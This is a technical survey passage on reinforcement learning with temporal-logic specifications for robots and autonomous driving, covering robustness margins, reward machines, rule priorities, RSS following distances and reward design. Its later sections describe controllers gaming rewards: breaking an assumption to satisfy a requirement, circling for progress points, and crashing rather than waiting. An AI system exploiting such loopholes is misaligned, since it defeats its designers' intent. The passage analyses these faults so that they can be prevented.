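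In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) call weighted-sum rewards ambiguous because their meaning depends on the weights, so a higher total may not mean the controller is doing its task better. A plain sum also can't naturally express the order of steps, such as preheating an oven before opening its door in their example.

Benchmarks that combine several scores into one have a similar problem. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) lists nuPlan among those that weight objectives without stating which take priority. nuPlan does set the whole score to zero after an at-fault collision, which in effect ranks avoiding collisions above comfort and progress, but it still trades those two off against each other.

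### Writing the requirement as a formula

In signal temporal logic (STL), a designer writes the requirement as a formula without weights. The smallest part of the formula is a predicate, an inequality about measured quantities at one moment. If $d(t)$ is the gap to the obstacle in metres, "the gap is at least 2 m" is the predicate $d(t) - 2 \ge 0$. Operators combine predicates and extend them over time. A subscript $[a,b]$ limits an operator to the window from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.

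Each operator has a rule for calculating a formula's robustness margin $\rho$ from the margins of its parts.

| Formula | When it holds | Margin at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge 0$ | the inequality is true now | $f(x(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | both hold | the smaller of the two margins |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | at least one holds | the larger of the two margins |
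| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window | the smallest margin of $\varphi$ in the window |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the window | the largest margin of $\varphi$ in the window |
| $\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$ ("until") | $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before it | $\max_{t'} \min\big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t''<t'} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\big)$ |

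In the last row, $t'$ ranges over the window and $t''$ over the moments from $t$ up to $t'$. "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" needs no separate rule because it means "not $\varphi_1$, or $\varphi_2$".

For the braking car, "the gap is always at least 2 m" becomes $G(d - 2 \ge 0)$, whose margin is the smallest gap in the run minus 2 m. If a crash again counts as a negative gap, a car that brakes at 40 m has a margin of 4.7 m on the dry road and −19.1 m on the wet one. A car that brakes at 60 m has a margin of 24.7 m on the dry road and 0.9 m on the wet one.

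Operators can also be nested. "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car slows to 1 m/s or less within three seconds" is

$$G\big(\text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow F_{[0,3]}(1 - v \ge 0)\big),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed. If a pedestrian steps out and the car's lowest speed in the next three seconds is 0.4 m/s, the "eventually" part has a margin of 0.6 m/s at that moment.

### Using the margin as a reward

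Because the margin is a number, an RL algorithm can try to maximise it. However, the margin for an "always" rule is a minimum over time, so it depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes 1 m too close for a tenth of a second has the same margin as a car that stays 1 m too close for a minute. During training, an improvement at any other moment does not increase the margin.

The minimum also compares quantities in different units. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) required a simulated cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The position part can never have a margin above 0.1, so neither can the whole formula. With angles in degrees, a pole leaning by 11 degrees over a centred cart scores 0.1, the same as an upright one. Dividing each quantity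 by its limit would fix this, since the leaning pole would then score 0.08 and the upright one 1. But the designer would then be choosing how much displacement is equivalent to one degree of lean, which is again a kind of weight.

Smoothing deals with the problem of the single worst moment. It replaces the minimum of $n$ values with

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta x_i},$$

which changes a little when any of the values changes. This gives optimisation methods a usable gradient. The result is below the true minimum by at most $(\log n)/\beta$. For a run with 50 recorded moments and $\beta = 10$ per metre, the error is at most 0.39 m, so the margin of 0.9 m on the wet road stays positive. With $\beta = 1$ the error can reach 3.9 m, enough to make a successful run look like a failure. The smoothed maximum errs in the other direction, so a smoothed "eventually" can be positive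 for a run that never reaches its goal.

Smoothing can change which solution is best for some values of $\beta$, although Li and colleagues state that it doesn't. For example, one run might have margins of 1 and 1 at two moments, and another might have margins of 0.9 and 5. The first run has the higher exact minimum (1 against 0.9), but with $\beta = 1$ the second has the higher smoothed value (0.88 against 0.31).

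The margin also depends on the past. Under the pedestrian rule, whether the car may still be travelling at 5 m/s depends on how long ago the pedestrian stepped out, which can't be determined from the car's current position and speed. Standard RL, however, assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption hold by redefining the state as the last several steps of the run. At ten decisions a second, a three-second rule needs about 30 past states, and a rule about the whole trip may need all of them.

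### Maximising the margin or the chance of success

Jones and colleagues also compared training for a high average margin with training for a high probability of meeting the requirement. They tested both on a simulated robot moving between coloured regions of a grid.

In the first task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a while. After 300 training runs, the controller trained on the margin and the one trained on the probability of success both succeeded every time. In the second task, the robot had to visit a blue and a green region every four time units. After 1,200 training runs, the controller trained on the margin always succeeded and the other never did.

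The second result is possible because training directly for the probability of success yields the controller most likely to succeed only when training is unlimited. Under that objective, a run that almost completes the cycle gets no reward, so the algorithm searches more or less at random until it happens to succeed. The margin gives partial credit for near misses, which guides the search. If no controller can meet the requirement, maximising the margin still selects the one that comes closest.

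Given enough training, however, the average margin can be the wrong goal. Suppose one controller has a margin of 10 m in 60 per cent of runs and −1 m in the rest, while another has a margin of 1 m every time. The first has the higher average, 5.6 m, but breaks the rule in 40 per cent of runs. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore maximise the probability of success and use the average margin only for evaluation.

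### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a requirement and assigns reward based on that progress. The requirement "visit the right-hand target, then the left-hand target, and never leave the track" needs only four modes: nothing visited, right-hand target visited, both visited, and failed. If the controller receives the current mode as an extra input, it doesn't need the history of earlier states.

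Deadlines complicate this because the machine must remember when each one started. The construction that Bozkurt and colleagues published in August 2026 handles them as follows:

1. It translates the STL formula into an automaton with a clock. Where the formula offers alternatives, the controller chooses a branch. Where several things must all hold, the machine follows several branches at once and divides a total probability of 1 among them.
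2. When a deadline starts to run, the machine adds a new clock to a list in its memory. The list records how much probability is in each mode for each clock.
3. After every observation, the machine advances the clocks and moves the probability between modes. A value close to a threshold counts as partly inside and partly outside.
4. The reward is a constant, 0.1 in their example, times the total probability in acceptable modes.
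5. The controller receives the memory list together with its normal observation.

Their example requires a signal that leaves the region between 3 and 5 to return within one time unit. A reading of 3.1 is just inside the edge, so the machine counts it as 60 per cent inside and 40 per cent outside. Half of that 40 per cent, or 0.2 of the total, moves to a branch with a new timer. The next reading, 5.0, is exactly on the edge, so half of the 0.2 counts as having returned in time. By the third reading, 3.8, the timer has reached 1.2, and the remaining 0.1 fails permanently. The reward is now 0.09 instead of 0.1. All three readings were inside the region, so the 10 per cent reduction is a penalty for staying close to the edge. The machine therefore rewards a safety margin, while its objective is still the probability of success.

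Bozkurt and colleagues show that a controller earning the maximum total reward meets the requirement with probability 1. A high total below the maximum guarantees much less, because the machine averages over branches that must all succeed. A controller that always meets one of two obligations and never meets the other can still earn half the reward.

The experiment covered five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to moving a robotic hand. The easier requirement was to visit two targets in order and stay within safe limits. The harder one also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison controllers trained on the STL margin and had either up to 500 past signal values as input or a network with its own memory. Controllers trained with reward machines reached a success rate of 1 on the easier requirement and came close to that on the harder one, where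 the other controllers did much worse. The experiment changed the reward and the form of memory together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

A version that treated every threshold as a yes or no succeeded about as often, but usually with smaller margins. Partial credit near thresholds therefore seems to affect a controller's margin of success more than its success rate. The main limit is memory, because each running deadline may need its own entry. The experiments allowed 50 entries, and the machine counts any further entry as a failure.

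### Events that come early or late

The margins described so far measure tolerance to changes in position, speed or another quantity. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) consider temporal robustness, the largest time shift a run can undergo and still meet its requirement.

One example is a factory vehicle that must fetch a workpiece within 10 minutes and bring it back within 20. If it reaches the exact centre of the pick-up area after 9 minutes and 50 seconds, its margin in space is as large as possible, but a delay of more than 10 seconds would break the requirement.

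Wang and colleagues propose two training goals. One is to maximise the probability that a run tolerates every delay up to a chosen limit $\delta$. The other is to maximise the average of the smallest spatial margin over those delays,

$$\rho_\delta = \min_{0 \le k \le \delta} \rho(\text{run delayed by } k).$$

Smoothing converts the largest or smallest value over a run into a sum of step-by-step rewards, which ordinary RL can handle. The controller's state contains its recent history, as in the method of Jones and colleagues, plus another $\delta$ steps. Protecting against longer delays therefore makes the learning problem larger.

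### Rules in order of priority

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. The car could not satisfy a formula that required it to both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, and such a formula doesn't specify which rule to break.

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, with ties allowed. No improvement on a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one. To score a run, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the broken rules. In a rulebook with a collision rule at the top, a second rule below it and two equal clearance rules at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking all three lower rules gives a score of 6, which is less than the 8 for breaking the collision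 rule alone.

This score is also a weighted sum, but its weights guarantee the order for any single run. That guarantee does not hold for averages over many runs. Suppose one controller collides in one run out of ten and is otherwise perfect, while another never collides but passes slightly too close on one side in every run. Their average scores are 0.8 and 1.0, and since lower scores are better, the average favors the controller that collides.

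### Nineteen rules for driving

*ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, formalises 19 rules, most of them in STL. The rules cover collisions, the drivable area, the correct side of the road, time to collision, clearance, speed, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. More than $10^{35}$ orderings of 19 rules are possible, so Chang and colleagues sort them into groups and rank the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by road compliance, with progress and comfort last. Users can change the order, for example to let an ambulance drive against traffic.

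Each rule also has a violation score that measures how badly a run breaks it, which a yes-or-no test can't do. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains. For a collision between vehicles, it is the kinetic energy that both lose. If a 1,500 kg car brakes 40 m before a fixed obstacle on the wet road, it hits the obstacle at 11 m/s and loses about 90 kJ. If it brakes at 60 m on the road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, it hits at 6.3 m/s and loses 30 kJ.

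Sometimes the ordinary STL margin isn't informative enough. A natural measure for leaving the road is the area of the car outside it, but that area stops growing once the whole car is off the road. Chang and colleagues therefore add the square of the car's distance from the road.

The rulebook was tested against human judgement on a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. It agreed with the human preference in 80.9 per cent of comparisons, about as often as models trained on such data, which scored between 78.4 and 82.3 per cent. Individual people typically agreed with the group's choice about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The test left out progress and comfort, so it did not examine how people weigh safety against progress.

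Some disagreements concerned blame. When pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rulebook favoured swerving to restore the clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Agreement also fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent when the rule required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road.

Chang and colleagues then tested two controllers in the simulator MetaDrive, one rule-based and one trained by RL with PPO. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports, and an automated search chose details such as speeds to provoke violations. The table gives the average rulebook score, on a scale where 1 means a run broke every rule.

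| Scenarios | Rule-based | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 0.265 | 0.105 |

PPO scored much lower in near-accidents and slightly higher in common traffic. These scores are averages, so PPO may not have had fewer collisions. PPO also broke at least one rule in about 97 per cent of runs in common scenarios, compared with 77 to 86 per cent for the rule-based controller. These figures include minor violations, and the search made violations more likely, so they are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

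### Training on traffic law

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, March 2025) used the STL margins of three German motorway rules as rewards. The rules require the car to keep a safe following distance and to stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign, and they forbid driving faster than traffic to the left except in congestion.

A planner that looks only two seconds ahead can miss rule violations that come later. A car overtaking a long truck, for example, may obey every rule for those two seconds but be unable to return to the right lane before the sign. To address this, Huang and colleagues train a network to estimate the margin a car can expect in the long run, and a conventional planner uses the estimate to choose between trajectories.

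In a test with a sign at 300 m, the immediate rule margin began to fall at 250 m and the learned estimate at about 230 m. The estimate also fell earlier in the left lane, where the car needs more time to move over. At 25 m/s, the 20 m difference gives the car another 0.8 seconds. Part of this gain may come from the network's longer detection range, which was 100 m compared with 50 m for the baseline.

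Huang and colleagues report learning curves and maps of these estimates, but not how often the car broke each rule. They rank the three rules but train on each separately, with a weighted bonus for progress, so the experiment does not test the ranking.

In November 2026, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues published *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, which reports rule violations. They trained a driving model first by imitation on about 20,000 images from CARLA, then by reinforcement learning on three rules from the UK Highway Code: Rule 125 on safe speed, Rule 126 on following distance, and Rule H on priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They wrote the rules in first-order logic, which lacks the time windows of signal temporal logic (STL), and checked each proposed action by projecting the car's motion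 a short time ahead. Each action scored 1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke. The reward was the average of these scores, with a penalty for departing from the expert's action.

The model trained only by imitation broke Rule H every time the rule applied, while the best version trained with reinforcement learning never broke it. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. Following distance improved only slightly, probably because it also depends on the car in front.

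Dagda and colleagues then left each rule out of the reward in turn. The table gives violation rates in per cent.

| Rules in the reward | Rule H | Rule 125 (speed) | Rule 126 (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Without Rule H | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Without Rule 125 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Without Rule 126 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Omitting Rule H raised violations of it from 0 to 6.1 per cent. Dagda and colleagues conclude that controllers mainly learn from each rule the behaviour it describes. That fits the result for following distance but not the one for Rule H, because removing either of the other rules raised Rule H violations almost as much. One possible explanation is that all three rules reward slowing down, so removing any of them weakens the controller's tendency to do so. The best RL version did brake more and accelerate less than the other two. The reward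 contained no term for completing the trip, so a controller could exploit the rules by driving too slowly.

Dagda and colleagues compared the driving model's proposed actions with recorded scenes rather than letting it drive, so its mistakes could not build up as they do in closed loop. The same vision-language model identified pedestrians and road conditions for both the reward and the final test. If it misses a pedestrian, Rule H does not apply, and the driving model passes.

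### Why a large margin can be fragile

Kapoor and colleagues describe the margin as roughly how much a signal could change before the verdict on it changed. But a different road changes the whole run, and the margin does not measure how large that change will be.

A car with a larger margin can tolerate less change in the road than a car with a smaller one. On the dry road, where the available deceleration is 6 m/s², the car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes 40 m before the obstacle has a margin of 4.7 m. It breaks the 2 m rule once the available deceleration falls below 5.3 m/s², a loss of 12 per cent. A car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes 12 m before the obstacle has a margin of only 1.7 m, but it keeps to the rule until the deceleration falls below 5 m/s², a loss of 17 per cent.

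A claim about tolerance therefore needs the smallest margin over a stated set of environments, which may include other drivers who try to make the car fail. Automated searches for failures often use the margin to find the worst cases. For the car that brakes at 60 m, the smallest margin over all roads where it can brake at 3.5 to 6 m/s² is 0.9 m, assuming that nothing else changes. If the brakes respond 0.05 seconds late on the wettest of those roads, the car travels another metre and breaks the rule.

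## What if other agents, or the controller itself, work against the specification?

Other drivers may brake, close a gap or refuse to move, and some requirements cannot be guaranteed against every possible driver. A controller can also meet a requirement to the letter in a way its designer never intended.

### The requirement as a game

To get a guarantee against other agents, researchers write the problem as a game with two players. The controller moves in some states, and in the rest an opponent moves, standing for everybody else. The goal is often a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL. LTL also has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it works with facts that are either true or false, such as "the robot is at the charger", and has no time windows. If $\mu$ is the controller's strategy, $\nu$ the opponent's and $\varphi$ the formula, the controller's objective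 is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \Pr\nolimits_{\mu,\nu}(\text{the run satisfies } \varphi).$$

*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* shows how RL can find such a strategy without a model of the game:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton that reads the run step by step. Each transition of the automaton has a number, called its colour. The run satisfies the formula if the largest colour that keeps recurring is odd.
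2. The learner adds the automaton's current mode to the state.
3. With $\kappa$ colours, numbered from 0, and a small number $\epsilon$, a step of colour $k$ has the discount factor $1-\epsilon^{\kappa-k}$. It earns a reward of $\epsilon^{\kappa-k}$ if $k$ is odd and nothing if $k$ is even.
4. An algorithm called minimax-Q estimates the value of each action. It assumes the best next move wherever the controller moves, and the most harmful one wherever the opponent moves.

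With these rewards, the total approximates the probability of success. If only one odd colour recurs, each reward equals 1 minus the discount factor, so the total is 1. If only even colours recur, there is no further reward. Suppose colours 1 and 2 alternate forever, with $\kappa = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The run fails because the largest recurring colour is even. Its total is about 0.01, because the heavier discounting at colour 2 removes nearly all later reward.

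The drawback is slow learning, because the discount factor can be very close to 1. With seven colours and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is $1-10^{-14}$ for colour 0. A faster version starts with one colour and adds others only when the run requires them. In one test, a robot on a grid had to keep visiting a charger and another region while an opponent could make it slip sideways towards a danger zone. The faster version learned this task, but an earlier method did not.

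In another test, a simulated robot arm moved between two targets after an opponent placed an obstacle in the worst of five random positions. The arm learned a near-optimal strategy in about 1.4 million steps. The proof that learning finds the best strategy applies only to games with finitely many states, so it does not cover the arm's neural network. The opponent also moves only once per run, so it is much weaker than a driver who keeps reacting.

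### Requirements with assumptions

Designers usually limit the opponent by stating an assumption. An assume-and-guarantee requirement has the form

$$\varphi_{\text{assume}} \Rightarrow \varphi_{\text{guarantee}}.$$

For example, a car might have to stay at least 2 m from anything ahead, provided that the driver behind always keeps 40 m away. That gap lets the car brake hard without being hit from behind.

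The flaw is that "if A then G" also holds whenever A is false. A controller can therefore meet the requirement by breaking the assumption, and an STL reward can encourage this. The margin of the whole requirement is the larger of the guarantee's margin and the negative of the assumption's margin. Suppose the driver behind stays 45 m back and the car never comes closer than 10 m to anything ahead. The guarantee's margin is 8 m and the negated assumption's is −5 m, so the run scores 8 m. If the car instead cuts in 10 m in front of another driver, the negated assumption's margin rises to 30 m, so the run scores at least 30 m even if the car then hits the vehicle ahead.

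A designer can prevent this by making assumptions only about things the controller cannot influence, like the grip of the road. When an assumption concerns other drivers, the requirement needs a rule against provoking them, such as a ban on cutting in recklessly.

### How hard might the car ahead brake?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such assumptions and duties for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided other drivers' mistakes stay within reasonable limits.

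For a car following another, the worst case within those limits is that the leader brakes as hard as the rule allows for, while the follower accelerates until it responds and then brakes only as hard as it must. The required gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, $a_{\text{min}}$ is the least braking it must then apply, and $a_{\text{max}}$ is the leader's assumed hardest braking.

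Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 m before it responds and 55.1 m while braking, and the leader covers 25 m, so the required gap is 40.4 m. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
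| As above | 40.4 m |
| Leader can brake at 9.4 m/s² | 44.1 m |
| Follower can brake only at 3.5 m/s² | 48.3 m |
| Follower takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Allowing for a leader that stops instantly adds 25 m to the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because the follower would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. But cars can brake harder than 8 m/s². Ahrens and colleagues measured a best dry-road average of 9.4 m/s². A follower 40.4 m behind a car braking that hard could have almost 4 m too little room to stop unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s².

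When the gap becomes too small to be safe, the follower must make a "proper response" by braking at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. A collision can only follow an unsafe gap, and a follower that responds properly from the moment the gap becomes unsafe always stops in time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how a safety system can use such a rule to supervise another controller, which could be a learned one. The safety system takes over when the gap becomes unsafe and returns control when the rule holds with some margin.

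#### Objections and replies

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that RSS is safe and optimal for following in a lane. The main dispute is therefore whether real traffic fits the model.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that a car must know quantities such as road grip and braking ability, which vary widely and are uncertain. Cautious values for all of them leave the car little freedom to drive, while optimistic values undermine the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. The car must still detect that it is on ice to use the right values.

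*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) questions how RSS assigns blame, because a vehicle may help other road users by departing from the proper response. RSS partly addresses this with a rule that a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

Recent work tends to use RSS alongside other measures. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a hostile car's path against a reference driver to check who was responsible for a crash. Its main reference driver brakes gradually, which is closer to human braking than switching between "safe" and "unsafe", and RSS is a cross-check. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) says an advantage of rules like RSS is that people can inspect their assumptions, but adds that the rules' suitability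 depends on how the vehicles' paths meet, the motion model and the parameters.

### When no strategy always wins

Suppose a robot has to arrange boxes on a table that a person can also move. The person can always undo the robot's work, so no strategy guarantees success. A method that accepts only strategies that guarantee success will find no strategy for the robot.

Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, look instead for admissible strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other does at least as well against every possible behaviour of the person and better against at least one. Admissible strategies always exist, but some are reckless, so the method chooses among them according to the situation:

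- **The robot can force success.** It takes the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost and, among equals, the one that costs least if the person helps.
- **Success depends on the person.** It avoids any state from which the task would be impossible, while keeping a route to the goal open.
- **The person could make the task impossible whatever the robot does.** It acts "hopefully", assuming that the person will not make the ruinous moves, and prepares for the worst of the others.

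In one example, a robot must dry a particular box and then complete one of two arrangements. The person can reach one spot that the robot cannot, and a box left there is lost for good. At the start, the person could put the box that needs drying there, so the robot cannot guarantee success. It tries to grasp the box before the person moves it. Once it has the box, it can prevent the loss by putting it where the person cannot move it out of the robot's reach. The robot then waits for a chance to finish the task.

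The hopeful strategies at the start also included going to a different box, on the chance that the person would move the important one to a drying place. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledge that such behaviour can be too optimistic. On a road, a car using such a strategy might pull out in front of a lorry on the assumption that the lorry driver will brake. The method uses no probabilities, so it treats a person who would take the box once in a thousand attempts the same as one who would always take it.

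Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis*, make the controller less cautious by assuming that the other agent has its own goal. The controller (the leader) commits to a complete plan. The other agent (the follower) then chooses any actions that satisfy its own STL requirement, which the leader knows. The leader's plan must succeed whichever of those actions the follower takes.

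This is an assume-and-guarantee requirement of the form "if the follower succeeds, so does the leader", and it has the same loophole, because the leader can satisfy it by making the follower's goal impossible. Cui and colleagues close the loophole in their "cooperative" solution by requiring that the follower can succeed. In their "antagonistic" solution, the leader deliberately blocks the follower, on the assumption that the follower will then do nothing.

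They computed both solutions for a robot that a leader and a follower steer together, each with its own regions to visit. The leader's margin was about 0.36 when it cooperated and 1.00 when it blocked the follower, so a controller that maximises its own margin would block. In a second example, two follower robots had to stay within one unit of the leader while visiting their own regions. The leader took a detour to make this possible, which reduced its own margin almost to zero and left little room for error.

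The assumption that a blocked agent gives up is hard to defend in traffic, where a blocked driver may force a way through. Both sides also fix their plans at the start, so they cannot react to each other later. The approach is better suited to robots that tell each other their goals than to strangers on a road.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

RL searches for whatever earns the most reward, so it can find faults that the reward's designer overlooked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for such faults and applies them to 19 publications on RL for driving.

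One way to check a reward function for driving is to compare the total reward it gives a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total it gives a car that stays parked. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

Another check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. If $G$ is the total reward of a trip, the break-even chance of success $p$ satisfies

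$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns 50 for progress and loses 200, and parking earns nothing. Driving then scores the same as parking on average when the probability of success is $p = 0.6$, or three successful trips for every two crashes. The car covers 40 km in those five trips, so under this reward, crashing every 20 km is no worse than parking.

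Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers have in the United States. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties mild, since a car penalized heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a controller that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty as the driving improves. They also found that 13 of the 19 publications used reward functions that rewarded habits, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as outcomes. A reward for never changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

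A reward can fail these checks without making the trained car crash. The reward that Fan and colleagues used for left turns in 2025 also scores a crash above standing still, yet their PPO controller completed every turn when nobody attacked it. The fault made no difference there because a safe turn scored higher than a crash. It matters when the controller cannot complete the trip safely and must choose between waiting and taking a risk.

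#### Circling and refusing to wait

Rewarding a robot for approaching its goal without penalizing it for moving away creates a common loophole. Knox and colleagues cite the case of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles under such a reward. If each metre of progress earns 1 point, a circle 10 m across earns about 10 points per lap, so 20 laps earn as much as reaching a goal 200 m away. Subtracting a point for each metre in the wrong direction cancels the points gained by circling.

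Knox and colleagues found no equally blatant loophole in the driving papers, probably because designers had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until obvious failures disappeared. Subtler loopholes remain, such as one that let the Tartu controller avoid a red-light penalty by driving round the stop line.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to reward design. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one consequence. When a stationary obstacle blocks a car's path, a person would wait, but the car may drive into the obstacle if the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for a collision.

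Whether crashing gives a higher return than waiting can depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.999$. With a collision penalty of 50, the car waits at $\gamma = 0.99$ and crashes at $\gamma = 0.999$. An engineer who raises $\gamma$ to make the car plan further ahead could therefore introduce the fault by accident.

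Abouelazm and colleagues add a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles, based partly on RSS distances, and do not penalise the car for running out of time. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, cars trained with their reward had 21 per cent fewer collisions on average than cars trained with the comparison rewards, and made more progress.

### Can a program repair the specification?

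Replacing the reward with a formula removes some of these faults. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) go further, claiming that LTL specifications "inherently" prevent a mismatch between intended and learned behaviour, but this holds only if the formula expresses the intention. Manganaris and colleagues note that it is far from clear what it means for a system to behave "as desired".

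*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, December 2025) introduces AutoSpec, a program that revises a specification when the controller fails to learn it. AutoSpec treats a task as a chain of stages, and in each stage the robot must reach one region while avoiding others. It trains a controller for each stage. If a controller succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries several changes to the specification in turn. The table shows success rates from tests in simulated buildings, each designed around one fault.

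| Fault in the specification | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a room with no way out | Keep only the part that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points make success impossible | Use the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

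If none of these changes works, AutoSpec searches for another route through regions already in the specification. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate on the whole task from about 20 to 60 per cent, while average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. Tasks with many stages remain difficult even when each stage usually succeeds. With five stages and a 90 per cent success rate at each, the whole task succeeds only 59 per cent of the time.

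AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with an algorithm that spread training over all the stages at once, several stages had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not improve them.

AutoSpec also cannot correct a specification that describes the wrong behavior. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the revised specification also satisfies the original. This prevents AutoSpec from making a task easier by dropping a safety rule, but it also means that AutoSpec can only narrow what the designer wrote. If the original omits pedestrians, nothing prompts AutoSpec to add them. A controller that exploits a loophole still satisfies the specification, so it never triggers a revision.

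### Robust pursuit of the wrong goal

Adversarial training makes a controller better at pursuing its objective under disturbance, even if the objective is wrong. Training the circling bicycle against gusts of wind would teach it to keep circling through them. Without that training, a gust might end the circling and draw attention to the faulty objective.

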